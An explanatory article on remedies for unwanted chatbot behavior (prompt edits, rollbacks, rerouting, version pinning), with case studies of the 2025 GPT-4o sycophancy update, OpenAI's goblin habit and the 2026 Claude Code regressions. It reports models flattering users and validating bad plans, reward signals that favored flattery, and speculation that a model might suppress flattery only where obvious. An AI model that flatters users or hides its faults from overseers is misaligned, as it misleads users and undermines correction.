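# System prompt edits, model rollbacks, rerouting and version pinning as ways to undo an AI model's behavior

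## The parts of a deployed chatbot and what each remedy changes

The developer that trained an AI model and runs it on its own servers has three ways to undo unwanted behavior once people are using the model. It can edit the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before every conversation), roll back to an earlier version of the model, or reroute messages to a different model. A business that builds a product on the model can also use version pinning, which means it asks for one fixed version and stays on it while other users are moved to a different one.

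In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, made it flatter its users. This fault is usually called sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company edited the system prompt late on a Sunday and began a rollback the next day.

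Here, "remedy" means any of the four measures, and "flawed version" means the model or configuration whose behavior the developer wants to undo. Each remedy changes one part of a larger system, and none by itself changes what users and the model stored while the flawed version was running.

### What goes into a reply

The central part of a deployed chatbot is the model, a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model is good at predicting what comes next in a text, and the trained weights then determine how it responds to input. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. Checkpoints allow a weight rollback, which replaces the weights in service with those of an earlier version.

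A chatbot's answers depend on both the model's weights and the software that runs it. When a user sends a message, software on the developer's servers assembles a long text from several sources, and the model continues that text one small piece at a time. At each step the weights give a probability for every possible next piece, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. The same question can therefore get different answers, so bad behavior is a matter of how often it happens. For example, a flawed version flatters users more often than its predecessor, and a remedy lowers that rate.

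The assembled text normally opens with the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer or an operator (a business running its own product on the model) places before every conversation. OpenAI calls some system prompts "developer prompts". System prompts can set much of a chatbot's manner. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI updated the system prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant to make the model more conversational by default, according to the company's *Model Release Notes*.

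Material about the particular user comes next. Saved memories are notes about a user that the service keeps outside the model and adds to later conversations. Customizations are lasting settings that a user or customer chooses, such as custom instructions ("answer briefly, I am a nurse") or a personality. A ChatGPT reply can draw on both. Depending on the plan and region, it can also draw on past chats, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*.

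The conversation so far comes next, including the model's own earlier replies. The model has no other record of the chat, so the software has to supply the history again at every turn.

Settings and the router also shape the reply, though neither is part of the text. The most familiar setting is reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's levels run from Instant through Medium, High and Extra High to Pro, and a user's plan determines which are available. The router decides which model answers a request. In the document that accompanied GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI described a router that chooses between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needs and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Once a user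 reaches a usage limit, a smaller model takes over.

All of this fits in one line:

y ~ P(y | x; θ_v, s, c, h, m), with v = R(x, h, a)

The symbols mean the following:

- y is the reply, and "~" means "is a random draw from".
- P gives the probability of each possible reply.
- x is the user's new message.
- v is the version that answers, and θ_v is that version's weights.
- s is the system prompt.
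- c is the configuration around the weights: reasoning effort, the rule for picking the next piece of text, the classifiers that screen messages for safety, and the chips and software that do the arithmetic.
- h is the conversation so far.
- m is the stored user material, that is, saved memories and customizations.
- R is the router, and a is what it has to go on about the account: the plan, any model the user has asked for, the allowance left.

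A prompt edit changes only the system prompt, s. A weight rollback changes the weights, θ, so everyone the flawed version was serving gets the older weights. Rerouting changes which version, v, handles a message, so the flawed weights can stay on the servers and keep serving some people while other messages go elsewhere. Pinning keeps v fixed for one customer, regardless of where the router sends other customers' messages.

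A rollback and a reroute can look alike from the outside because a different model starts answering in both cases, but a rollback withdraws a model version entirely, while a reroute sends only some requests to another model. In June 2025, OpenAI rolled back a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. Later that year, the company was using its router to send sensitive parts of conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to reasoning models, while the faster model continued to handle everything else.

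### Faults outside the weights

A chatbot's bad behavior often comes from the parts around the model rather than the model itself. In spring 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, investigated complaints that its programming assistant Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes, each affecting a different letter of the formula.

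The first change came on March 4, when Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long at the high setting that the program seemed to have frozen. Users found the model less intelligent after the change, and Anthropic reversed it on April 7.

Another problem was in h. From March 26, the software was supposed to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning again on every later turn. The model kept working with less and less of the record of why it had acted as it did, so it seemed forgetful and repetitive to users. The fix came on April 10.

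The last change was to the system prompt, s. A line added on April 16 told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. When engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time to measure each one's effect, one evaluation showed that this line caused a 3% drop. The line was gone by April 20.

Rolling back the weights would not have fixed any of these problems, because all three changes were in Anthropic's products and not in the models. Businesses that call the models directly from their own software were unaffected for the same reason. The prompt line worsened both Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had just released, and the older Opus 4.6, so a user who went back a version would still have had the problem.

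Changing a default or deleting a line of text takes very little time, yet the lower effort setting stayed in place for 34 days and the faulty clearing of history lasted 15. Most of that time passed before the company knew which part to change and had decided to change it. Early complaints were hard to distinguish from ordinary user feedback, and internal tests did not at first reproduce the problems. In the case of the effort setting, the company also tried making the choice more visible before it gave up on the new default.

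In an earlier episode, Claude users reported poor answers in August and September 2025. InfoQ (2025) reported Anthropic's finding that infrastructure bugs alone were responsible. A routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour. A misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPU chips corrupted output from three models, and a compiler bug disrupted the step that narrows the choice to the most likely next pieces of text. In the formula, the routing error belongs to R and the other two bugs belong to c, while θ was sound throughout.

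A developer first has to work out which part of the chatbot is at fault. A prompt edit can still mask a fault in the weights, θ, and developers often use one as a stopgap. The flawed weights still produce the same tendencies, and the new instruction works against them.

### How stored notes carry a flawed version forward

The developer can set most of the terms in the formula to whatever it likes at any moment. Stored user material is different, because it builds up over time, and a model does much of the writing. In symbols:

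m(t+1) = W(m(t), h(t); θ_v)

Here t numbers a user's conversations, m(t) is what the service has stored before conversation t, and h(t) is now the full text of that conversation. W is the procedure that updates the notes, and θ_v is the weights of the model that carries it out. (Customizations are part of m too, but users mostly write those themselves; the formula is about the notes.)

ChatGPT has moved steadily toward this picture. When saved memories came out in April 2024, ChatGPT wrote them only during a conversation, mostly in response to a strong cue such as a request to remember a trip. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process that goes through past chats and curates memories without being asked. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the much more capable system that replaced it in June 2026. The new system also revises existing notes. For example, a note that the user is going to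 Singapore in July becomes a note that the user went once the trip is over. m(t) appears on the right-hand side of the formula because the system uses old notes to write new ones.

Suppose a flawed version, with weights θ_f, serves one user's conversations up to number n, and then the developer restores the older weights θ_0. The next reply is a draw from

P(y | x; θ_0, s, c, h, m(n+1)), where m(n+1) = W(m(n), h(n); θ_f).

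A rollback restores the earlier weights but leaves in place the notes that the flawed version saved about users. Suppose a user asks whether to leave a steady job for a business idea, and the flawed version calls the idea brilliant. It could then save the note "User is a gifted entrepreneur about to launch a company", where a sounder version would have written that the user was thinking about it. The restored model treats the saved note as a fact about the user, since nothing in the wording shows that it came from the flawed version.

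*Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) distinguishes the writer, the model that turns a history into stored memory, from the reader, the model that later uses that memory to answer. The paper studies upgrades, in which a new model commonly inherits an old memory store because rebuilding it would cost too much or the original record is gone. A rollback reverses the direction of the handover, so the flawed version is the writer and the older model that replaces it is the reader.

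A developer can only partly avoid the problem by having a separate, sound model write the notes, because that model works from h(t), which contains the flawed version's replies. Even a careful model that summarizes a conversation full of praise will tend to record some of it, if only because the user went along with it. Deleting the notes but keeping the chats may also let similar notes return. According to OpenAI, a ChatGPT user who turns Memory off and later on again may get new notes made from chats still in the history.

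If a conversation is still open when the model changes, the replacement receives the earlier model's replies as part of the conversation history, even without the notes. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued with newer models, according to its announcement at the time. That was a routine retirement, not a response to a fault, but a rollback passes on the earlier replies in the same way.

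Restoring a model's older weights leaves customizations in place. A user who is tired of flattery may write "be blunt and never praise me" in the custom instructions. After the rollback, that line remains and pushes a normal model toward harshness. A fine-tuned model, which is a customer's own copy of a model after extra training on the customer's data, also counts as a customization, although in the formula it belongs in θ. Restoring the older weights for the general public does not change that copy.

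Stored material doesn't necessarily do much damage. Many notes are harmless under any version (the user is vegetarian, the user lives in Leeds), and if the model writing the notes is sound, it may eventually correct or drop the doubtful ones. OpenAI reported that in the 2025 episode memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence that memory did so broadly. The formula shows where effects can remain after a remedy, but their size has to be measured.

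### What a pin holds fixed

Version pinning is mainly for customers who use a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one company's software call another's. Each request names either a snapshot or an alias. A snapshot is a model version with an identifier that the provider promises not to reassign. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a newer snapshot at any time. Version pinning means requesting a snapshot instead of an alias.

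The model behind an alias can change often. OpenAI updated chat-latest, its alias that follows the model in ChatGPT, on August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026, according to its *Changelog*. The company recommends other models for products in regular use.

The two kinds of name are not always easy to tell apart. In Anthropic's catalog, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that model, whereas claude-sonnet-4-6, which has the same format, is itself a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* says it is a common misconception that names like claude-sonnet-4-6 are aliases. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a survey of how providers disclose changes to their models, lists claude-sonnet-4-6 among the aliases at one point, though elsewhere it correctly describes identifiers of that generation as fixed.

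ChatGPT users have a choice similar to that between an alias and a snapshot. According to OpenAI, the menu entry "Latest" switches to the new version when one comes out, while a user who explicitly picked GPT-5.6 Sol stays with it. This is a weaker guarantee than a snapshot, though, because ChatGPT may continue with another model once the user reaches a limit on thinking.

Even a real pin fixes only part of the formula, namely v and therefore θ_v. The customer usually writes its own system prompt, so s stays fixed too, but the provider largely controls c. Anthropic promises not to alter the weights or configuration behind a model ID, but adds that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model can change and occasionally cause small differences in behavior. OpenAI assumes the same in an older guide, where it tells developers who want repeatable output to watch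 a response field called system_fingerprint, which identifies the backend configuration and can change while the model name stays the same.

Such changes can also be improvements. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug in image encoding that had degraded how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna understood pictures. The bug was in a layer that the model names don't cover, and OpenAI's announcement of the fix used the same names as before. The company advised customers who work with images to rerun their evaluations.

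Abraham and Bucknall sort these changes into layers. The model layer holds the weights. The system layer includes prompts, classifiers, retrieval, tools, routing and the reasoning budget. The surface layer covers differences between a company's chatbot and its API, and mid-session model swaps. Abraham and Bucknall provisionally define a silent update as a change in the system or its behavior that the provider does not disclose with a named version and a date. Silent updates can happen in any layer. The OpenAI image fix was not quite silent, because OpenAI gave a date and named the models. Outsiders still cannot independently confirm what a fixed identifier refers to on a given day.

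A pin keeps a customer on one snapshot, so it blocks later fixes as well as later flaws. A customer who pinned a good snapshot before the trouble started is safe from the flawed version, but one who pinned the flawed snapshot keeps it after the developer has moved everybody else back, for as long as the developer offers it.

### The four remedies side by side

The table assumes that the fault is in the weights, as in a sycophantic update. It sets the remedies against five questions.

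| | Prompt edit | Weight rollback | Rerouting | Version pinning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does it reset? | The system prompt, s | The weights, θ | The choice of version, v, for the messages it diverts | Nothing; it keeps v where it was |
| Whom does it cover? | Everyone whose conversations carry that prompt, but not API customers who write their own | Everyone on the flawed version, except customers pinned to it | Users whose messages match the routing rule | One API customer, and only if the pinned snapshot is a sound one |
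| How fast does it act? | Often within hours | About a day in the GPT-4o case | From the next message, if the other model has capacity to spare | Already in force for a customer on a sound snapshot; for others, once they change the name in their requests |
| What good changes go with the bad? | Few, though a new instruction can harm unrelated work | Every improvement that came in the same update | Whatever the flawed version did better, for the diverted messages | All later improvements to the weights |
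| What remains? | The flawed weights, open conversations, stored material | Open conversations and stored material | The flawed version for everyone else, and all stored material | Changes in the provider's serving layers, and anything the customer has stored |

The entries on speed measure time from the moment of decision. A new prompt can go out almost at once because it is a short text. Swapping weights across a large service is slower, and OpenAI gave stability as the reason for taking a day to do it. Rerouting is somewhere in between, since its speed depends on whether the other model is already running and how much extra traffic it can take.

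A rollback looks worst in the row on lost improvements, because developers combine many changes into one update and the old weights contain none of them. Removing the flattery while keeping, say, the fresher knowledge takes new training. A prompt edit avoids this loss, but it may only reduce the fault. It can also cause other problems, as in the Claude Code episode, where a single line about length harmed the quality of code.

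The bottom row lists stored material in every column. For pinning, this is because an API customer usually keeps its own records, which the developer can't clean up. In the other three cases, the notes are on the developer's servers. The developer could clear or rebuild them, but that would be a separate operation on m, and it could damage the good notes along with the bad.

### An invented example

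Some made-up numbers give a sense of proportion. No developer has reported them, and they are here only for the arithmetic.

A chatbot handles 1,000,000 conversations a day. Normally 5% of them (50,000) contain a flattering reply. Under the flawed version 20% (200,000) do, which is 150,000 more a day.

The developer edits the system prompt, and the share of conversations with a flattering reply falls to 10%. That is 100,000 conversations, still twice the normal number. The edit removes two-thirds of the excess within hours, without changing the weights.

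Next comes the rollback. It restores the 5% rate, except in the 8% of conversations that draw on notes saved in the flawed period, where the rate is 12%. The daily total is then

920,000 × 0.05 + 80,000 × 0.12 = 46,000 + 9,600 = 55,600.

Against a normal 50,000 that is 5,600 too many, or about 3.7% of the original excess of 150,000. More generally, the share of the excess that survives a rollback is

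q × (r_m − r_0) / (r_f − r_0),

where q is the share of conversations that draw on affected notes, r_m is the rate in those conversations after the rollback, and r_0 and r_f are the normal and the flawed rates. With the numbers above this is 0.08 × 7/15. If the notes were so potent that they kept the rate at the full 20%, the surviving share would equal q, or 8%. It could go higher only if old notes made the restored model flatter more than the flawed version ever did.

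The average is reassuring for the service as a whole, but it includes many people with no affected notes. For a user whose every conversation draws on affected notes, the rate is 12% instead of 5%, so 7 of the 15 extra percentage points remain, or nearly half. Heavy users with long histories are the most likely to be in that position.

The same calculation works for the other two remedies, leaving the notes aside. If the developer reroutes half of all conversations to a sound model, the daily total of conversations with a flattering reply is 500,000 × 0.05 + 500,000 × 0.20 = 125,000, somewhat worse than with the prompt edit. If a business customer with 10,000 conversations a day has been pinned to the earlier snapshot from the start, 500 of them have a flattering reply instead of 2,000, but nothing changes for anyone else.

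The order of the remedies also matters. If the rollback takes a day and, for simplicity, the old weights arrive everywhere at the end of it, a prompt edit at the start of that day prevents 100,000 flattering conversations. This is the reason to do both, even when the developer knows the prompt edit will not be enough.

The last factor is how long the flawed version ran before anyone acted. If it ran for four days, and each affected conversation counts as one flattering reply, people read 600,000 more flattering replies than they otherwise would have. At 5,600 a day, the leftover notes would take about 107 days to add as many again, assuming no one corrects them and they never go stale. Finding the fault a day sooner would have prevented 150,000 flattering replies, about as many as the notes add in 27 days. A perfect cleanup of the notes right after the rollback would prevent more than that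 only if the notes would otherwise have kept their effect for longer than 27 days. No remedy undoes the 600,000 replies already read, and some of the people who read them will have acted on them.

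## Company incident reports on prompt edits and model rollbacks

Developers rarely explain in public what went wrong with a model and how they fixed it. OpenAI and Anthropic have explained three incidents at some length, each with the fault in a different place. The flattery in the April 2025 GPT-4o update came from one set of weights. A habit of mentioning goblins, which OpenAI tried to remove from several models until spring 2026, was in both the weights and the data used to train later models. The decline in Claude Code's quality in March and April 2026 did not involve the weights.

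### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after its launch in May 2024. For each update, engineers test many small training adjustments separately, combine the ones that look good, and evaluate the combined model.

OpenAI chose the April update from many candidates, according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. One candidate, known internally as HH, did best in A/B testing, in which a small share of users get the new model and the company compares their behavior with that of other users. People preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep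 the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. But OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation for sycophancy, so the team had only its impression to offer as evidence, and the company chose HH because of its A/B results.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. It monitored the model for two days and by Sunday had decided to act. It changed the system prompt late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. Free users had the older model by Tuesday morning, and paying users were due to get it later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). A paying user who was among the first to get the update could therefore have had the flawed weights for about five days, including about a day and a half with the new system prompt.

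OpenAI located the fault in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which the model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. The signals cover such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The simplest way to write the overall rating is as a weighted sum:

r = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + … + w_k r_k

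Each r_i is the score from one signal, and w_i is the weight the developer gives it. OpenAI has not published its actual formula. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the primary reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

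A made-up example shows how this can happen suddenly. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the older signals and 0.4 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If thumbs ratings have weight w and the older signals have weight 1 − w, the honest answer's total is 0.8 − 0.4w and the flattering answer's is 0.5 + 0.4w. The totals are equal at w = 0.375, so training favors honesty at 0.35 and flattery at 0.40. A few adjustments that each look harmless can together cross a threshold like this. That fits OpenAI's early assessment that changes to user feedback, memory and fresher data had each looked beneficial separately but may have combined to make the model more flattering.

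#### The system prompt as a suspect

OpenAI employee Aidan McLaughlin had given a different explanation, the first from inside the company. He wrote after the Sunday edit that the company had launched the update with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had now found an antidote. The software developer Simon Willison then published the old and new prompts side by side in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, using copies that a well-known jailbreaker had extracted from ChatGPT. The old prompt had instructions to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe", while the new one had instructions to be warm and honest and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

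Willison later added a correction saying OpenAI had confirmed that the line about the user's vibe did not cause the trouble. Other observers reported that the line had been in the prompt long before the trouble started, in which case it could not explain the trouble by itself.

The instruction to "match the user's vibe" could still have contributed to the flattery, because a model newly trained to please might take it much further than its predecessor did. Testing this would require running the old and new weights with the old and new prompts, in all four combinations, and counting the flattering answers. OpenAI has not published such a test.

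The same gap makes it hard to say what the rollback achieved. Willison described the new prompt as a temporary workaround, but Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, described it as the prompt in use after the rollback. OpenAI's first post on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, lists refining system prompts among the steps planned beyond the rollback. If the new wording stayed, any improvement after April 29 came from the older weights and the new prompt together.

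OpenAI did not publish a rate of sycophantic answers for any stage of the episode. In one of the few outside checks, a CNN (2025) reporter asked ChatGPT after the rollback whether it thought she was a god. ChatGPT allowed for a metaphorical sense but said there is no evidence that any human is a literal deity. Elon Musk's chatbot Grok simply answered no. The check was a single question, and CNN reported no answer from the withdrawn version for comparison.

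#### What the rollback left behind

OpenAI rolled back to a version from late March, known internally as GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and that GG was one of them. OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in math, science and coding.

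So the rollback removed only the flattery that HH had added to GG. A rollback returns users to the predecessor's own rate of bad behavior, and nobody outside OpenAI knows GG's rate. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and describe a chatbot that acted as a yes-man for some users throughout the spring and summer. HH was in service for less than a week, so it can hardly explain a pattern that lasted months. OpenAI didn't make a less validating model the default until August, when it released GPT-5. Its use of a new model rather than an older one suggests that it had no earlier version that was both capable enough and free of the fault.

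Saved memories may also have outlasted the rollback. In its release note for April 25, OpenAI wrote that the update was also "optimizing when it saves memories". So for a few days, a more flattering model was saving memories about users under a changed rule for when to save them. OpenAI later said that memory had sometimes made sycophancy worse, so the company had looked at the connection at least briefly, and controlled experiments have since tested it more directly.

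OpenAI did not mention memory in its first post. In the second, it listed improvements to testing, launch decisions and communication, none of which concerned memories that already existed. In neither post did OpenAI report reviewing, marking or deleting the notes saved between April 24 and 29, though it may have done so without reporting it.

The Decoder noted when the update came out that the API alias chatgpt-4o-latest kept pointing to the newest ChatGPT model, so businesses that used it were exposed to the same update as ChatGPT users. OpenAI was offering GPT-4.1 to developers who wanted a more stable model.

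### The goblins in GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

A sillier fault was harder to remove. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI started checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI gave no absolute numbers, and at the time it did not find these figures especially alarming.

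The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and this time OpenAI looked at which users were getting them. ChatGPT offered a preset personality at the time called Nerdy, whose system prompt called for playful language and delight in the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so mentions per response were about 78 times as common with Nerdy as without it.

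A playful prompt might explain that difference, but it could not explain why the habit was also growing among users who had never chosen Nerdy. OpenAI therefore audited the rewards. Using its coding agent, Codex, it compared answers from training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. One reward signal stood out, the one meant to encourage the Nerdy personality. It tended to give the creature answers higher scores in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. (That is a share of datasets. OpenAI did not report how big the advantage was.)

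OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but it found that use of the words increased during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. Both kinds of conversation run on the same weights, and reinforcement learning does not guarantee that a habit learned under one prompt will appear only under that prompt.

#### How the habit reached the next model

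The habit also spread because developers reuse a model's own output as training material. Reinforcement learning produces huge numbers of sample answers, and some of them go into supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The Nerdy reward made creature answers more common among the samples, so a model that learned from them became more likely to mention creatures. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

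The loop resembles the one for saved memories, but at the level of the whole company:

θ_(n+1) = T(D_(n+1)), where D_(n+1) includes text written by a model with weights θ_n

A weight rollback puts an earlier generation of a model back into service but doesn't change the data used to train the later one. If the developer trains on that data again, the unwanted behavior can return.

Experiments outside OpenAI make it more plausible that a narrow reward can do this. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained models on scores from judge models that had slightly different preferences, for example for one animal over another. They scored each answer with two judges and split the reward into a shared part, c, which is the average of the two scores, and a trait part, s, which is half the difference. They then trained on

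r = c + αs

This equals the first judge's score when α = 1 and only the part the judges share when α = 0. In both setups tested with α = 0, the model still learned the required format but no longer picked up the judge's trait. The trait part made up only a few percent of the variance in the reward, so a small, consistent bias in the scores was enough to teach the model the trait.

The effect is also fragile. In one setup, the transfer disappeared when the researchers reworded the sentence that gave the judge its preference, without changing the preference itself. The experiments therefore support the general mechanism, but the claim that this particular reward caused the goblins depends on OpenAI's own audit.

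#### Why GPT-5.5 got an instruction

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward that favored creatures, and filtered creature words out of its training data. Retiring Nerdy should have immediately cut total goblin mentions by about two-thirds, assuming its former users then saw goblins only as often as everyone else. OpenAI saw mentions drop in GPT-5.4 Thinking and attributed the drop to the retirement.

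But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex, and OpenAI added a line to the developer prompt. Gizmodo's *Never talk about goblins* printed the line, which forbids mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request.

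A rollback would have been a poor alternative because no recent version was free of the habit. GPT-5.4 had it, as did GPT-5.1, where OpenAI first saw it clearly, and the company thinks it may have started even earlier. The last model before GPT-5.1 was GPT-5, which OpenAI had retired from ChatGPT in February. Returning to GPT-5 to fix a verbal tic would have meant giving up every improvement since. The same problem arose in a more serious form with GG in 2025. A rollback works well when the latest update introduced the fault, but much less well when the fault has built up over several updates.

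The instruction did not change the weights, so the habit should be able to return wherever the instruction is missing. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex with the goblin line removed, which lets users test this. Gizmodo described a search that a Google employee, Barron Roth, appeared to have run on chat logs from GPT-5.5 agents outside Codex. At least one agent had used "goblin" in its messages several times in a day.

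But the goblin habit does not always come back. *goblin mode 24 hours later*, a set of small tests from April 2026, put short questions to several GPT models through the API, ten times each, with and without the Codex prompt. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" all ten times under both conditions when asked to name a creature beginning with G. Without the prompt, it never chose "goblin" as its favorite word starting with "g" and ending with "n", while the older GPT-5.2 chose it eight times out of ten. GPT-5.5 also did not mention goblins when asked about fantasy and adventure.

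The author took this as evidence that reward training had not caused the habit. That conclusion seems too strong, since OpenAI found the creatures in metaphors, mostly in playful or coding contexts, and a one-word answer has no room for a metaphor. One reader commented that GPT-5.5, when instructed to be wry, had mentioned goblins and tiny hats every other turn. This suggests that a suppressed habit can return in the situations that used to bring it out, and that a test without those situations will miss it.

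The tests also showed that the Codex prompt, which is meant for programming work, reversed GPT-5.5's answer to an unrelated question. When asked whether goblins were good or bad, the model answered "bad" all ten times without the prompt and "good" all ten times with it. The whole prompt changed between the two conditions, so the goblin line may not be responsible.

### Claude Code, March to April 2026

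The three faults that Anthropic found in Claude Code also affected Claude Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, though not the API. Anthropic listed the models that each one reached:

| Fault | In service | Days | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium effort as the default | March 4 to April 7 | 34 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Reasoning deleted on every turn | March 26 to April 10 | 15 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
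| Length limits in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | 4 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Rerouting users to a different model would have helped about as little as a weight rollback, because Sonnet 4.6 had all three problems. Only the length limits required a prompt edit. Anthropic handled the other two with ordinary software fixes, changing a setting back and correcting the code.

Anthropic deliberately lowered the default effort to medium, which in its tests made the model much faster but slightly less intelligent on most tasks. Most people kept the new default even after the company made the choice more visible. When Anthropic dropped medium as the default, it set Opus 4.7 to a level above the original default and all other models to high.

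On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened two of GPT-5.2's thinking-time settings on purpose and a third, Extended, by mistake. It restored Extended on February 4.

#### The caching bug

The deletion bug came from an attempt to save users money. Claude Code caches text the model has already processed so that the next request can skip that work. The cache expires when a session sits idle, and the model then has to process the whole conversation again. Anthropic decided to drop the old reasoning first so that there would be less to process. But a bug made the program repeat the deletion on every later turn, keeping only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn disappeared.

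Because the text kept changing, it also stopped matching the cache. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. The change was meant to make sessions cheaper, but it probably made them more expensive.

The bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of tests and the company's own daily use of the product. It appeared only in stale sessions, and an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning hid it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Afterward it had Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 review the faulty code changes along with the surrounding code, and only Opus 4.7 found the bug.

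#### Testing the prompt line by line

Anthropic had tested the length limits for several weeks before release and found no regressions. During the investigation it used a broader set of evaluations for its line-by-line removals, which are called ablations. If S(L) is the score with the full set of lines L, the effect of line i is

Δ_i = S(L without i) − S(L)

A positive Δ_i means the model does better without the line. The length limits turned out to be such a line, causing a 3% drop on one evaluation.

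A difference this small is easy to miss. Suppose a model solves 70% of the tasks in a test, and a new prompt lowers that by three percentage points. If the runs are independent, the test needs about 1,900 tasks under each prompt for the drop to be twice the standard error. Comparing results task by task reduces that number, but a test of a few hundred tasks could still easily miss the drop. Anthropic did not publish the size of its evaluation or a margin of error, so outsiders cannot tell how precise the 3% figure is.

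Removing one line at a time can also miss the combined effect of several lines. Anthropic wrote that the length limits caused harm in combination with other prompt changes. If two lines both make a model too terse, removing either one may change little because the other is still there. Engineers would have to remove both together to see the full effect, and the number of combinations grows very fast with the length of the prompt.

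After the fixes, users had to do most of the remaining repairs themselves. Code that Claude wrote during the affected weeks stayed in their projects until somebody noticed a problem and rewrote it. One user on the forum Hacker News, who had not known about the lower default, estimated perhaps a day of repairs. On April 23 Anthropic reset usage limits for all subscribers, which restored some of their allowance but did not fix the code.

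### Whether prompt edits only hide the fault

In April 2025, some people doubted that a new prompt could fix GPT-4o's sycophancy. According to The Decoder, Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, argued that prompting cannot simply switch off sycophancy once fine-tuning has put it in a model's weights. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Goldman that an instruction against sycophancy might only teach the model not to be sycophantic "when it'll be obvious".

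Parakhin's point is true of the weights, but a prompt edit can still be worth making if it lowers the rate of bad answers. Adler's point is harder to answer because it casts doubt on how that rate is measured. Users complained about the flattery they could see, such as being told they were geniuses. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries recount that the withdrawn version also told someone who had jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea "has potential". An instruction against flattery could remove the word "genius" without changing that kind of answer. Complaints and scores on any test for lavish praise would then fall, while people would still get bad advice in a more sober tone.

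Nobody has published evidence for Adler's idea. The new prompt ran on the flawed weights for only about a day before OpenAI began rolling them back, and OpenAI said the edit was meant to reduce "much of the negative impact" but gave no figures. Testing the idea would require two sets of questions, one that invites obvious flattery and one that invites quiet agreement with a bad plan, each run before and after the edit.

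Prompt edits are useful because they are quick to make and undo. OpenAI had one in place on a Sunday night, a day and a half before it completed the rollback. Anthropic removed its length limits four days after introducing them. With GPT-5.5, adding an instruction was about all OpenAI could do without retraining the model.

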